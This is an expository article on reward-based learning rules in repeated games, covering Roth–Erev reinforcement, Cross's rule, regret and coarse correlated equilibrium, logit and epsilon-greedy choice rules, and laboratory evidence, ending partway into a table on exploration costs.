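# Reward-based learning rules as models of how agents adapt in repeated games

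## Repeated games and learners who see only payoffs

A player using a reward-based learning rule in a repeated game keeps a score for each available action, adjusts the scores as payoffs come in, and chooses high-scoring actions more often. Psychologists proposed the earliest such rules to describe how animals and people learn. Economists later used them to explain why subjects in laboratory games change their play with experience. Computer scientists, working largely apart from both, developed similar rules for programs that must make repeated decisions in an unknown environment.

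### The stage game and its equilibrium

In a stage game, each player picks an action once, without seeing the other players' picks, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game round after round. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.3 to action A. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

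Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, generated forty two-player games at random and had pairs of subjects play them over networked computers, each pair playing one game for 500 rounds. In every game both players choose between two actions, A and B, and the pair of choices sets the odds in a lottery for a prize of 4 cents. Game 37 serves well as a worked example. Player 1 wins the prize with these probabilities, and player 2 wins it with the probability that remains:

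| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0.82 | 0.92 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable here. If both play A, player 2 does better to switch to B, which cuts player 1's chances from 0.89 to 0.53. Player 1 then prefers B (0.92), player 2 switches back to A (0.82), and player 1 returns to A. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

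To find it, let p be the probability that player 1 plays A, and q the probability that player 2 does. Player 2 will mix only if both of its actions leave player 1 with the same chance of winning:

0.89p + 0.82(1 − p) = 0.53p + 0.92(1 − p)

This reduces to 0.46p = 0.10, so p is about 0.22. Player 1 will mix only if its own two actions win equally often:

0.89q + 0.53(1 − q) = 0.82q + 0.92(1 − q)

This reduces to 0.46q = 0.39, so q is about 0.85. In equilibrium player 1 wins roughly 83.5 per cent of the rounds, worth about $16.70 over 500 rounds, against $3.30 for player 2. (The nine pairs who played the game came fairly close to 0.22 on player 1's side and stayed far below 0.85 on player 2's.)

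Each round is a lottery that pays either the prize or nothing, so the equilibrium does not depend on the players' attitudes to risk. Their winning chances always sum to one, so they cannot use the bargains and threats that can sustain cooperation in other repeated games. The stage-game equilibrium therefore remains the relevant prediction for all 500 rounds.

It is an awkward target for learning, though, because when player 2 plays A 85 per cent of the time, player 1 wins equally often with A, with B and with any mixture of the two, and so gains nothing by settling on 0.22. One action pays player 1 more than the other only when player 2 moves away from 85 per cent. If player 2 plays A half the time, for instance, player 1 wins 71 per cent of the time with A and 87 per cent with B.

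### What a learning rule adds

An equilibrium is a resting point, but the concept doesn't explain how players get there, how long they take, or what they do on the way. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, a review of the theory, point out that rationality doesn't explain this either, because players may all be rational, and all know that the others are, and still hold mismatched expectations about what the others will do. Yet in experiments, play after several rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first round, which suggests that experience moves players toward equilibrium when reasoning alone does not. A learning rule is a hypothesis about how this happens, and given starting scores, it predicts play in every round, not only at the end.

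Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared games in which perfect equilibrium, the standard equilibrium for games with successive moves, gives nearly all the gains to one player. In a market game, where several buyers made offers to a single seller, subjects in four countries reached that outcome within ten rounds. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and both get nothing if the offer is rejected. Ten rounds brought subjects no nearer to the equilibrium. The same simple learning rules, started from the subjects' initial behaviour, reproduced both results. A plausible reason for the ultimatum result is that rejecting a low offer costs the responder very little but costs the proposer a lot, so proposers learn to moderate their demands faster than responders learn to accept them. The comparison was less useful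 for choosing among the rules, because variants with quite different long-run predictions behaved much alike over the period the data covered.

### Act, receive, update, choose again

Under all the rules, the player chooses an action with probabilities that depend on its current scores, receives a payoff, updates the scores, and chooses again.

In Roth and Erev's basic version, the payoff is added to the score of the action just played, and the other scores stay the same. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to its score. Suppose player 1 in game 37 starts with a score of 1 on each action, and the prize counts as a payoff of 1. Player 1 picks each action with probability one half. If player 1 picks B and wins, the score of B rises to 2, and the probability of picking B in the next round is two thirds. If player 1 picks B and loses, the scores don't change. Player 1 never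 needs to know the table of winning probabilities, the other player's action, or even that there is another player.

This update uses the realised payoff, which is the payoff a player receives for the action it took. In game 37 that payoff is always 0 or 1, never a winning probability such as 0.89 or 0.53. The winning probabilities show up only as long-run averages, which can be close together. If player 1 plays A 30 per cent of the time, player 2 wins about 16 per cent of its rounds when it plays A and about 20 per cent when it plays B. A player 2 who sees only its own payoffs has to detect that gap from a sequence of zeros and ones.

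The foregone payoff is what an action not taken would have paid in the same round. A learner who sees only payoffs never observes it. Erev and colleagues' subjects had more information. They knew the four probabilities and learned the opponent's action after each round, though not whether the opponent had won the prize, so they could work out what the other action's chances would have been.

### Regret

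Regret is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff obtained. For example, in three rounds of game 37, player 1 might play A, B, A while player 2 plays A, A, B. Counting the winning probability as each round's payoff keeps lottery luck out of the sum.

| Round | Player 2's action | Player 1's action | Payoff of that action | Payoff of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
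| 1 | A | A | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 2 | A | B | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 3 | B | A | 0.53 | 0.92 |

Player 1 earned 0.89 + 0.82 + 0.53 = 2.24. Playing A in every round would have earned 0.89 + 0.89 + 0.53 = 2.31, and playing B in every round would have earned 0.82 + 0.82 + 0.92 = 2.56. B was the best single action, so the regret is 2.56 − 2.24 = 0.32. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review for economists, defines regret per round, which gives about 0.11 here.

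Regret compares player 1's payoff only with that of the best single action played in every round. Matching player 2's action in every round would have earned 2.70, which is more than this benchmark and gives a regret of −0.14. The benchmark also holds player 2's actions fixed, although a real opponent might have reacted if player 1 had played B three times in a row. Calculating regret requires the last column of the table, so a learner who sees only payoffs cannot calculate its own. Some rules nevertheless keep regret low without using that column. A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponents do.

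Low regret corresponds to coarse correlated equilibrium, which is looser than Nash equilibrium. Slivkins's (2019) textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes it through an imaginary coordinator who draws a pair of actions from an announced distribution and recommends one to each player. Before hearing the recommendation, each player must commit either to following it or to playing some fixed action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by choosing a fixed action while the other follows the recommendation. Formally, the condition is E[U(a, b)] ≥ E[U(a′, b)] for both players and every fixed action a′, where U(a, b) is a player's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays b, and the expectation is over pairs (a, b) drawn from the distribution.

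The record of past play can serve as the coordinator's distribution, with each pair of actions weighted by how often it occurred. The condition is then that neither player has positive regret. Whenever all players use no-regret rules, the record of play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. That set includes every Nash equilibrium, but it also includes other distributions. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 to both players. If a coin toss decides which player gets scissors and which gets paper, each averages 0. Committing to rock also averages 0, committing to paper averages −3.5, and committing to scissors averages −2.5, so nobody gains by committing and the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet a player who is told to play paper knows that the opponent has scissors and would rather play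 rock. Correlated equilibrium is stricter and rules this out, because it lets players reconsider after they hear the recommendation.

In a constant-sum game such as game 37, the gap closes in the respects that matter most, because each player's own frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash strategy and each receives the equilibrium payoff. In other games, coarse correlated equilibrium has the advantage of being attainable. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is provably hard (PPAD-complete) even for two players once the game is no longer constant-sum. If a computer that sees the whole payoff table cannot find one quickly in every game, a simple learning procedure probably cannot either.

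### Where the rules came from

The idea that animals repeat actions that succeed entered psychology as the law of effect. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) held that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Larger satisfactions strengthen the link between situation and response more. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one the animal does nothing to avoid, so an observer could apply the law without knowing what the animal felt. He also thought that timing mattered. He expected a cat to learn quickly to escape from a box whose door opened one second after the cat turned a button, but almost certainly never to form the habit if the door took 500 seconds to open.

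Mathematical versions followed in the 1950s. Patrick Suppes, in *Estes' Statistical Learning Theory*, dates the new era to a 1950 paper by William Estes, followed in 1951 by two papers by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller. Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, described the common scheme, in which an organism chooses repeatedly among a finite set of responses, and its probabilities for the next choice depend on its present probabilities, the response it made and the event that followed. These models adjusted the probabilities directly instead of deriving them from separate scores. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied theirs to dogs in avoidance training, rats in a T-shaped maze and people facing a two-way choice. Erev and colleagues recount that larger and more varied data sets eventually led researchers to reject these models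 as well, and interest waned.

Economists revived reward-based learning rules in the 1990s, when experimenters had long records of subjects playing the same game many times and needed a model that fit them better than equilibrium did. Roth and Erev chose their rules to respect both the law of effect and the power law of practice, the observation that learning curves start steep and then flatten. Adding payoffs to scores produces the flattening without any extra assumption, because one more payoff of 1 shifts the choice proportions less and less as scores accumulate.

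Online learning, the branch of computer science that studies sequential decisions under uncertainty, has a separate history. Hartline traces it from James Hannan's work in 1957 through Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth (1994) to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1997). Freund and Schapire's method, now usually called Hedge or multiplicative weights, multiplies an action's weight by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have earned. This work aimed to do nearly as well as the best fixed action on any sequence of payoffs, even one chosen by an adversary, and had nothing to do with psychology. But Hedge is a special case of experience-weighted attraction, a formula that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho fitted to the behavior of laboratory subjects in 1999.

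### Two readings of one formula

Because of this double origin, the same formula can be read as a description of behaviour or as an algorithm with a guarantee. As a description, it is a claim about what people, animals or firms do, and data on their behaviour can refute it. Roth and Erev therefore let their learners respond only to what the subjects could observe. An algorithm is a procedure that somebody may choose to run, and we judge it by how well it performs against every possible opponent. A proof or a counterexample settles that question, whether or not any person has ever behaved that way.

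Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argued that research on learning in games had several distinct agendas and ought to separate them. In practice, the descriptive and algorithmic agendas still draw on each other. Fudenberg and Levine observe that experimental data on learning are noisy and discriminate poorly between rival rules, so theorists have fallen back on the assumption that people tend to adopt whatever serves them well in the situations that matter to them. On that view, a guarantee that a rule performs well is indirect evidence that people use it. Hartline treats no regret as a relaxed form of rationality. A player who always plays a best response satisfies it, and so do many simpler players, so assuming only low regret is weaker than assuming equilibrium.

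That inference can fail in both directions. Subjects may show low regret without following any rule in the family, for example because they worked out the game in advance. A rule that is sensible in ordinary conditions may also offer no protection in bad ones. Always playing the action with the best record so far is optimal when payoffs come from a fixed lottery, as Hartline notes, but an opponent who can predict the player's next choice can hold the player to a payoff of zero in every round.

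## How payoffs change a learner's scores

The oldest rules in this family have no separate scores and record the effect of past payoffs directly in the choice probabilities. Later rules use payoffs to update scores, which then determine the probabilities. The player either adds each payoff to the score or averages it in. The difference is slight over one round, but over 500 rounds it affects how soon learning slows down, whether a player can get stuck on a poor action, and how much the units of payment matter.

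### Moving the probabilities directly

In Bush and Mosteller's models of the early 1950s, each event, such as a reward or its absence, turns the old probability p of a response into a new one:

new p = s·p + (1 − s)·L

The limit point L is the probability that endless repetition of the event would produce, and the slope s is the fraction of the old probability that carries over into the new one. With a slope of 0.9, and L = 1 after a win and L = 0 after a loss, a player who chooses an action with probability 0.5 moves to 0.55 after a win and 0.45 after a loss. Later events count for more, so a win followed by a loss gives 0.495, while a loss followed by a win gives 0.505. The order makes no difference only if the two events have the same limit point or one of them leaves the probability unchanged.

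Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, took this approach into economics, with a monopolist and a simple market as applications. In the rule that now carries his name, the size of the move depends on the payoff. If the player takes action k and receives x, then

new p(k) = p(k) + a·x·(1 − p(k))

new p(j) = p(j) − a·x·p(j), for every other action j

The step a is a constant, small enough that a·x never exceeds 1. Suppose player 1 in game 37 starts from equal probabilities, plays B and wins, and the prize counts as a payoff of x = 1. With a = 0.1, the probability of B rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. After a loss, x is 0 and the probabilities stay the same.

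A single win moves the player much further than it should if the aim were to find the better action quickly and surely. When player 2 plays A half the time, B wins 87 per cent of the time for player 1 and A wins 71 per cent. Half the time player 1 tries B and usually gains 0.05 on it, and half the time player 1 tries A and usually loses 0.05. The average movement towards B is only 0.5 × 0.05 × (0.87 − 0.71) = 0.004 per round. (With very small steps, these average movements trace out the replicator dynamics, as Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, found.)

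Under both rules, the change in a probability depends only on its current value and the latest event. A player at 0.5 who wins moves to 0.55, whether in round 1 or round 400. Learning therefore need not slow down with experience, though the changes get smaller as a probability nears 1.

Cross's rule can also lock a player into one action. If the step is 0.5, the player starts with equal probabilities of choosing A and B, and A always gives a payoff of 1, then the probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875 and so on as long as the player keeps choosing it. The product of these probabilities tends to about 0.29, so about 29 per cent of such players choose A in every round, whatever payoff B would have given. A step of 0.1 cuts this to about 0.3 per cent but slows learning.

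### Adding payoffs to a score

Roth and Erev's basic model, which Harley had proposed in 1981 as an approximation of evolutionary dynamics, avoids both problems. In symbols, a player who takes action k and receives x sets

new q(k) = q(k) + x

and, as before, chooses each action in proportion to its score. If S is the total of all the scores, the probability of k changes as follows:

new p(k) = p(k) + [x / (S + x)]·(1 − p(k))

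This is Cross's formula with the fixed fraction a·x replaced by x/(S + x), which shrinks as the total grows. If player 1's scores are both 5 and player 1 wins with B, the probability of B becomes 6/11, or about 0.545, almost the same as under Cross's rule with a step of 0.1. If both scores are 45, the same win gives 46/91, or about 0.505. The payoff and the starting probability are the same in both cases, but the probability rises only about an eighth as much in the second.

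Learning curves flatten for this reason, and they flatten faster for players who earn more. In game 37, player 1 wins 83.5 per cent of rounds at equilibrium, so winning the 80 prizes needed to raise a total from 10 to 90 takes about 96 rounds. Player 2, who wins 16.5 per cent of the time, needs about 485. The model therefore implies that player 2 remains responsive to new payoffs for nearly the whole experiment, while player 1 settles down within the first hundred rounds.

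The starting total, which Roth and Erev call the strength of the initial propensities, therefore matters as much as the starting probabilities. They set it to 10 in their simulations, the same order of magnitude as the payoffs. When they tried 100, early learning was slower, but they saw no other difference.

Lock-in also disappears, at least in its strict form. With starting scores of 1 and 1 and an action A that always pays 1, the chances of choosing A in successive rounds are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The probability of an unbroken run of n choices of A is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero as n grows, so the player eventually tries B again, though it may take many rounds.

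### Averaging payoffs into a score

A total mixes up two things, how well an action has paid and how often the player has taken it. An average separates them. In the averaging rule, a player who takes action k and receives x sets

new q(k) = (1 − w)·q(k) + w·x

where w lies between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the score moves a fraction w of the way from its old value to the latest payoff. Computer scientists use the same update under the name Q-learning, for the special case of a problem with a single state and no weight on future payoffs. Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, reached it from economics. Their score is the player's own assessment of what an action will pay, the update adds a proportion of the player's surprise, and the player simply picks the action with the highest assessment.

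Erev and colleagues fitted a version with w = 0.25 to their random games, setting each action's starting score to the average payoff from random choice. For player 1 in game 37, that is (0.89 + 0.53 + 0.82 + 0.92)/4 = 0.79. If player 1 plays B and wins, B's score rises to 0.84. If player 1 loses, it falls to 0.59. The loss moves the score nearly four times as far as the win because player 1 expects to win. For player 2, whose scores start at 0.21, a win moves the score further than a loss.

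| Rule | Starting point | After B wins | After B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, step 0.1 | probability of B 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Roth and Erev, scores 5 and 5 | probability of B 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.50 |
| Roth and Erev, scores 45 and 45 | probability of B 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| Averaging, w = 0.25 | score of B 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The right-hand column shows the main difference in behaviour. When the player adds payoffs, playing an action never makes it less attractive, as long as payoffs are never negative. When the player averages them, a payoff below the action's current score makes the action less attractive, even if the payoff is decent in absolute terms.

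With a constant w, recent payoffs always dominate an action's score. At w = 0.25, the last ten plays of an action carry 94 per cent of the weight. This helps if the opponent keeps changing, but it also means that the score never settles. If player 2 plays A half the time in every round, player 1's score for A keeps fluctuating around 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and the score for B around 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.13. These fluctuations are about as large as the 0.16 gap the player is trying to detect.

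Alternatively, the step can shrink as an action is played more. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, studied a rule in which the score is a true running average and the starting score counts as N earlier payoffs. After C plays of an action, the next payoff moves its score 1/(C + N + 1) of the way toward that payoff. With N = 30, the value that best fitted their data when they combined the rule with a strategy of avoiding losses, the first payoff moves the score 1/31 of the way and the payoff after a hundred plays moves it 1/131. Averaging can therefore produce flat learning curves, but unlike adding, it doesn't do so automatically.

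### Cutoff, spillover and forgetting

Roth and Erev tried three changes to their basic model. Each has its own parameter and addresses a problem that arises in long runs.

With a cutoff, the player permanently drops any strategy whose probability falls below a threshold, here 0.01. Without one, the model's long-run predictions can depend on events too improbable to ever occur in an experiment. In the simplified ultimatum game, the proposer can demand any whole number from 1 to 9 out of a total of 10. A proposer who starts with equal scores adding up to 10, and who earns 5 a round from the same demand, drops every untried demand after 21 rounds. With a cutoff, the player can also drop a good strategy by bad luck and keep a worse one. Even a strategy that does worse than another against every possible opponent can displace the better one if it earns something and the player repeats it often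 enough.

Spillover (also called experimentation, error or generalisation) keeps strategies from dying out. The player credits a fraction 1 − ε of the payoff to the strategy played and splits the rest equally between its neighbours. With ε = 0.05, a proposer who successfully demands 7 adds 6.65 to the score of 7 and 0.175 each to the scores of 6 and 8. The idea has a basis in animal experiments, in which rewarding one response also strengthens similar ones. With spillover, no strategy can reach a probability of 1, because in the long run each neighbour of a dominant strategy keeps a probability of about ε/2. This protects only the neighbours, so a much better strategy at the other end of the scale does not benefit. A strategy at either end of the scale has only one neighbour, so it keeps the spare share itself. This slightly favours the highest demand in the ultimatum game, which is the equilibrium,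 so the way spillover is set up does not explain the model's failure to reach it.

Forgetting limits how flat the learning curve can become. At the end of each round the player multiplies every score by 1 − φ. This leaves the current probabilities as they were, since all scores shrink in proportion, but it stops the total from growing without limit. If the player earns m per round on average, the total changes from S to (1 − φ)(S + m), and it stops changing when

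S = m·(1 − φ)/φ

With φ = 0.001, the cap is 999 times the average payoff, which in game 37 is roughly 834 for player 1 and 165 for player 2. Once the cap is reached, each new payoff has about the same influence as the one before, and the model behaves much like Cross's rule with a very small step.

At that value of φ, forgetting hardly matters within an experiment. After 500 rounds, player 1's total would be about 334 with forgetting and 428 without it. Roth and Erev included the parameter mainly to show how their variants differ in the very long run, and the differences appeared only in the ultimatum game, which they simulated for up to a million rounds. With φ = 0.075, the cap on the total would be only about twelve times the average payoff, and the player would remain responsive throughout. Both forgetting and experimentation improved the predictions in Erev and Roth (1998), *Predicting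 How People Play Games*. Sarin and Vahid reanalysed its data in a paper with the same main title.

### Payoff units, reference points and aspirations

All of these rules are sensitive to how the experimenter writes down the payoffs. The basic model can produce negative probabilities if payoffs can be negative. For example, a player with scores of 5 and 5 who loses 6 is left with a score of −1 and a total of 4, which implies a probability of −0.25. One remedy, which Sarin and Vahid include in the model they test against their own, is to subtract the lowest possible payoff from every payoff. The worst outcome then leaves the scores unchanged, and every other outcome raises the score of the chosen action. But this assumes that the player knows the lowest payoff in advance.

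The choice of units also matters when payoffs are positive. If the prize in game 37 counts as 2 rather than 1, a win from scores of 5 and 5 raises the winning action's probability to 7/12, or 0.583, instead of 0.545. If both players receive an extra payoff of 1 in every round, even losing with B raises its probability, to 6/11. Wins and losses become harder to tell apart and learning slows, although the extra payoff gives the players no reason to act differently.

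People do respond to such changes, but in a more complicated way. In the 1999 experiments, Erev and colleagues had subjects guess for 500 trials which of two events would occur, one of which came up 70 per cent of the time. In an earlier study of this task, subjects who earned 4 points for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one chose the frequent event less often than subjects who earned 2 and −2, or 0 and −4. Subtracting a constant from the payoffs made people learn faster. A similar comparison in a two-player game with 56 students gave a smaller difference in the same direction. Yet the researchers found no effect when one group's payoffs were 6 and 2 and another's were −2 and −6. Both groups learned about as slowly as the 4-and-0 group.

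The first attempt to explain why players learn faster with payoffs of 2 and −2 used a reference point, ρ, a running level against which the player measures each payoff. The player adds x − ρ to the score, where x is the payoff, and after each round ρ moves a little towards the payoff just received. In the original parameters it moves 2 per cent of the way after a payoff below ρ and 1 per cent after one above it. A tiny positive floor keeps the scores from going below zero. This model reproduces the faster learning, but it fails when a large constant is added to every payoff. With 100 points added, ρ needs more than a hundred rounds to catch up, and until then every payoff counts as a large gain. The model then predicts that players still choose almost at random after 500 rounds, even when one action is always right. Two revised models fit the data better. One speeds up both forgetting and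 the reference point when payoffs are far from their usual range. The other combines the averaging rule with a strategy of choosing whatever has led to fewer losses. The first did better on previously published games and the second on the guessing tasks, so it is unclear which is better.

An aspiration level plays the same role in models that update choice probabilities directly. A payoff above the aspiration makes the player more likely to repeat the action, and one below it makes repetition less likely. If the aspiration is fixed and too high, even the best action yields payoffs below it, so the player keeps abandoning that action. In *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, Börgers and Sarin (2000) let the aspiration move towards the payoffs the player receives, and found that this can improve long-run performance by correcting an aspiration that is too high.

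Aspirations also distort learning, as the guessing task shows. Suppose a right guess pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and the aspiration is one half. After a right guess the player moves a fraction a/2 of the way towards that guess, and after a wrong one the same fraction towards the other, so the move is always towards the event that just occurred. If p is the probability of guessing the frequent event, it changes on average by (a/2)·(0.7 − p) per round, so it approaches 0.7 and stays near it. The player then guesses the event about as often as it occurs, which economists and psychologists call probability matching. These guesses are right 58 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing the frequent event would be right 70 per cent of the time. Human subjects also tend to match probabilities after 100 or 200 trials, though with longer experience they drift slowly towards the better choice.

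Learners do not always end up matching. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a player who usually sets the aspiration to an average of its old value and the best average payoff so far, but occasionally sets it above that best average. The player is therefore never fully satisfied and keeps trying the alternatives, and in the long run chooses only actions that maximise expected utility.

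In some games the aspiration determines what players learn as well as how fast. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If the aspiration lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, two defectors are both dissatisfied and inclined to change. A lone cooperator is also dissatisfied, so only mutual cooperation satisfies both players. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) analyses a model of this type that Macy and Flache proposed in 2002. This push toward cooperation weakens if the aspiration adapts too quickly, because cooperating no longer brings satisfaction once the aspiration has caught up with the cooperative payoff.

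### Noisy payoffs

In Roth and Erev's basic model, a player can learn more slowly from a lottery than from a sure payment with the same expected value. A payoff x moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction x/(S + x) of the remaining distance to 1, where S is the total of the scores. This fraction rises less than proportionally with x, so a small chance of a large prize moves the probability less on average. If S is 1, a sure payment of 0.105 moves the probability 9.5 per cent of the remaining distance, while a 10.5 per cent chance of a prize of 1 moves it 5.25 per cent on average. If S is 10, the figures are 1.04 and 0.95 per cent, so the difference is large only early on. Under Cross's rule, the move is proportional to the payoff, so the average move is the same in both cases and noise only spreads players around it.

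Psychologists had long known that animals and people learn more slowly when a reward follows an action only some of the time. Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006), in *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, tested how this affects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In one treatment, payoffs were certain, and two cooperators earned 10.5 cents each. In another, each payoff in cents became a percentage chance of winning a dollar, so two cooperators each had a separate 10.5 per cent chance. In both treatments, players learned each other's choices after every round.

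In the first experiment, 172 subjects played 200 rounds and met a new partner each time, so they had nothing to gain from building trust. When payoffs were certain, cooperation fell to about 10 per cent within 20 rounds. When payoffs were lotteries, it took 180 rounds to fall that far. In the second experiment, 198 subjects played 20 matches of ten rounds each, with one partner per match. When payoffs were certain, players learned to cooperate early in a match and defect near its end. First-round cooperation rose from 61 per cent in the first match to 93 per cent in the last, while tenth-round cooperation fell from 22 to 7 per cent. With lotteries, first-round cooperation rose from 40 to 48 per cent, which was not a significant change.

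Noise therefore raised cooperation where people learn to defect with experience and lowered it where they learn to cooperate. Slower learning predicts both results. Risk aversion cannot easily explain them, because it would make cooperation less attractive in both experiments.

The lotteries also gave players extra information to base their choices on, so the researchers added a treatment in which payoffs were certain and players saw the results of lotteries that did not affect their earnings. Behaviour was almost identical to that with certain payoffs alone. Choices from one round to the next give more direct evidence. After both players had cooperated, a player who won the lottery cooperated again 83 per cent of the time, and one who lost it 68 per cent. When the lotteries did not affect earnings, the figures were 87 and 85 per cent. A player who worked out expected payoffs from the partner's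 choice would have had no reason to react to the lottery result.

The partner's choice still mattered more than the lottery. Players with lotteries cooperated less from the start, at 40 per cent in the first round against 61 per cent for players with certain payoffs. Among sessions that started at 50 per cent, those with certain payoffs learned to cooperate and the one with lotteries did not. Part of this difference probably comes from the interaction between players, because someone whose partner is slow to cooperate earns less from cooperating and so has less reward to learn from.

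## How scores become choices, and how learners explore

A choice rule turns the scores of the available actions into probabilities of playing them. The rule determines how much better an action must look before the player mostly takes it, and how often the player still takes the others. It also determines what a player who sees only its own payoffs can learn, because such a player must take an action to learn its payoff.

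### From scores to probabilities

Under Roth and Erev's proportional rule, only the ratio of the scores matters. With scores of 0.9 for action A and 0.6 for action B, the player picks A 60 per cent of the time. Doubling both scores changes nothing, but adding 1 to both cuts A's share to 54 per cent. The rule suits scores that are running totals, because the action a player takes more often keeps pulling ahead. It works poorly with averages, because a player who knew exactly that A yields 0.9 and B yields 0.6 would keep picking B 40 per cent of the time indefinitely.

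Under the logit rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its score), where λ is the payoff sensitivity. With two actions this gives

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·(score of A − score of B)))

Now only the difference between the scores matters, and scores may be negative. At λ = 5, a lead of 0.3 gives A a probability of 0.82. Adding 1 to both scores doesn't change this probability, but doubling them raises it to 0.95. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only if the unit of payoff is known. Erev and colleagues estimated λ = 8 for their averaging learner in the random games. They describe payoffs as 0 or 100 points, but the estimate only makes sense if the prize is counted as 1, because on the 100-point scale a one-point lead would make the choice almost certain.

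Computer scientists often use a cruder rule called epsilon-greedy. The player takes the action with the highest score, except that with probability ε it picks an action at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the leader gets 95 per cent of the choices whether it leads by 0.3 or by 0.001, and the shares swap abruptly when the scores cross. (Programs that set prices often use this rule with an ε that shrinks over time.)

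### Score minus a penalty

The logit rule looks arbitrary, but it solves a simple problem. Suppose the player chooses probabilities p(k) to maximise its expected score minus a penalty for concentrating play on few actions:

Σ p(k)·s(k) − (1/λ)·Σ p(k)·ln p(k)

Here s(k) is the score of action k. The second sum is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when the player always takes the same action and lowest when all actions are equally likely. The probabilities must add to one, so at the maximum a little more probability must be worth the same on every action:

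s(k) − (1/λ)·(ln p(k) + 1) = the same number for every k

Solving for p(k) gives ln p(k) = λ·s(k) + a constant, which is the logit rule. When λ is large, the penalty is small and the player nearly always chooses the action with the highest score.

Other penalties give other rules. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, analyse the whole family. Replace the entropy term by the quadratic penalty ½·Σ p(k)². With two actions, the same condition becomes

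p(A) = ½ + ½·λ·(score of A − score of B)

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. At λ = 5, a lead of 0.1 gives A a probability of 0.75, and a lead of 0.2 or more gives it everything. The difference lies in what happens near zero. The slope of p·ln p goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0, so giving a neglected action a sliver of probability always lowers the entropy penalty by more than it costs in score. The quadratic penalty has a finite slope there, and a player whose scores differ enough simply drops the worse action.

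| Scores of A and B | Proportional | Logit, λ = 5 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Quadratic penalty, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 and 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

*Probability of choosing A under each rule.*

Other penalties instead keep more probability on poor actions than the logit rule does. One is the Burg entropy, with penalty −Σ ln p(k), which Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013) list in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*. If λ times the lead is 10, the logit rule gives the trailing action a probability of about 0.00005, and the Burg penalty gives it 0.09.

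The penalty can represent either the effort of making sure that one takes exactly the intended action or a deliberate preference for spreading one's choices. The logit rule can also be derived without a penalty, by assuming that the player adds a random shock to each score and chooses the action with the highest sum. If the shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, the probabilities are exactly logit. So one cannot tell from the formula alone whether a player is hedging or making mistakes.

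### Noise, trials and spillover

Separate mechanisms in these models lead learners to explore, meaning to play actions that do not look best, and a single fitted parameter often combines the effects of all of them.

The parameter λ controls the noise in choice. The player picks the worse action more often when the scores are close, without setting out to learn anything. If the scores match the true payoffs, noise lowers the average payoff by the difference between the two payoffs times the probability of picking the worse action. For payoffs of 0.9 and 0.6 at λ = 5, the loss is 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.055 a round. With two actions the loss can never exceed about 0.28/λ, because large mistakes become rare faster than the loss from each one grows. The noise can also vary during play. In one of their models, Erev and colleagues divide λ by a running average of how far the player's payoff falls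 short of the best recent one, so a player whose payoffs vary a lot chooses more randomly.

ε sets how often the player makes deliberate trials, whatever the scores, so these trials lower the average payoff only a little when the actions are nearly equal and more as the gap widens. Spillover works through the update, raising the scores of similar actions. Suppose a player using the proportional rule on running totals credits 5 per cent of every payoff to the other action. With payoffs of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, the expected change in B's choice probability is zero when that probability is about 13 per cent. This is well above 5 per cent because B's own payoff of 0.6 also adds to its score whenever the player chooses it.

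| Source of exploration | Parameter | Cost per round, 0.9 against 0.6 | Cost per round, 0.9 against 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
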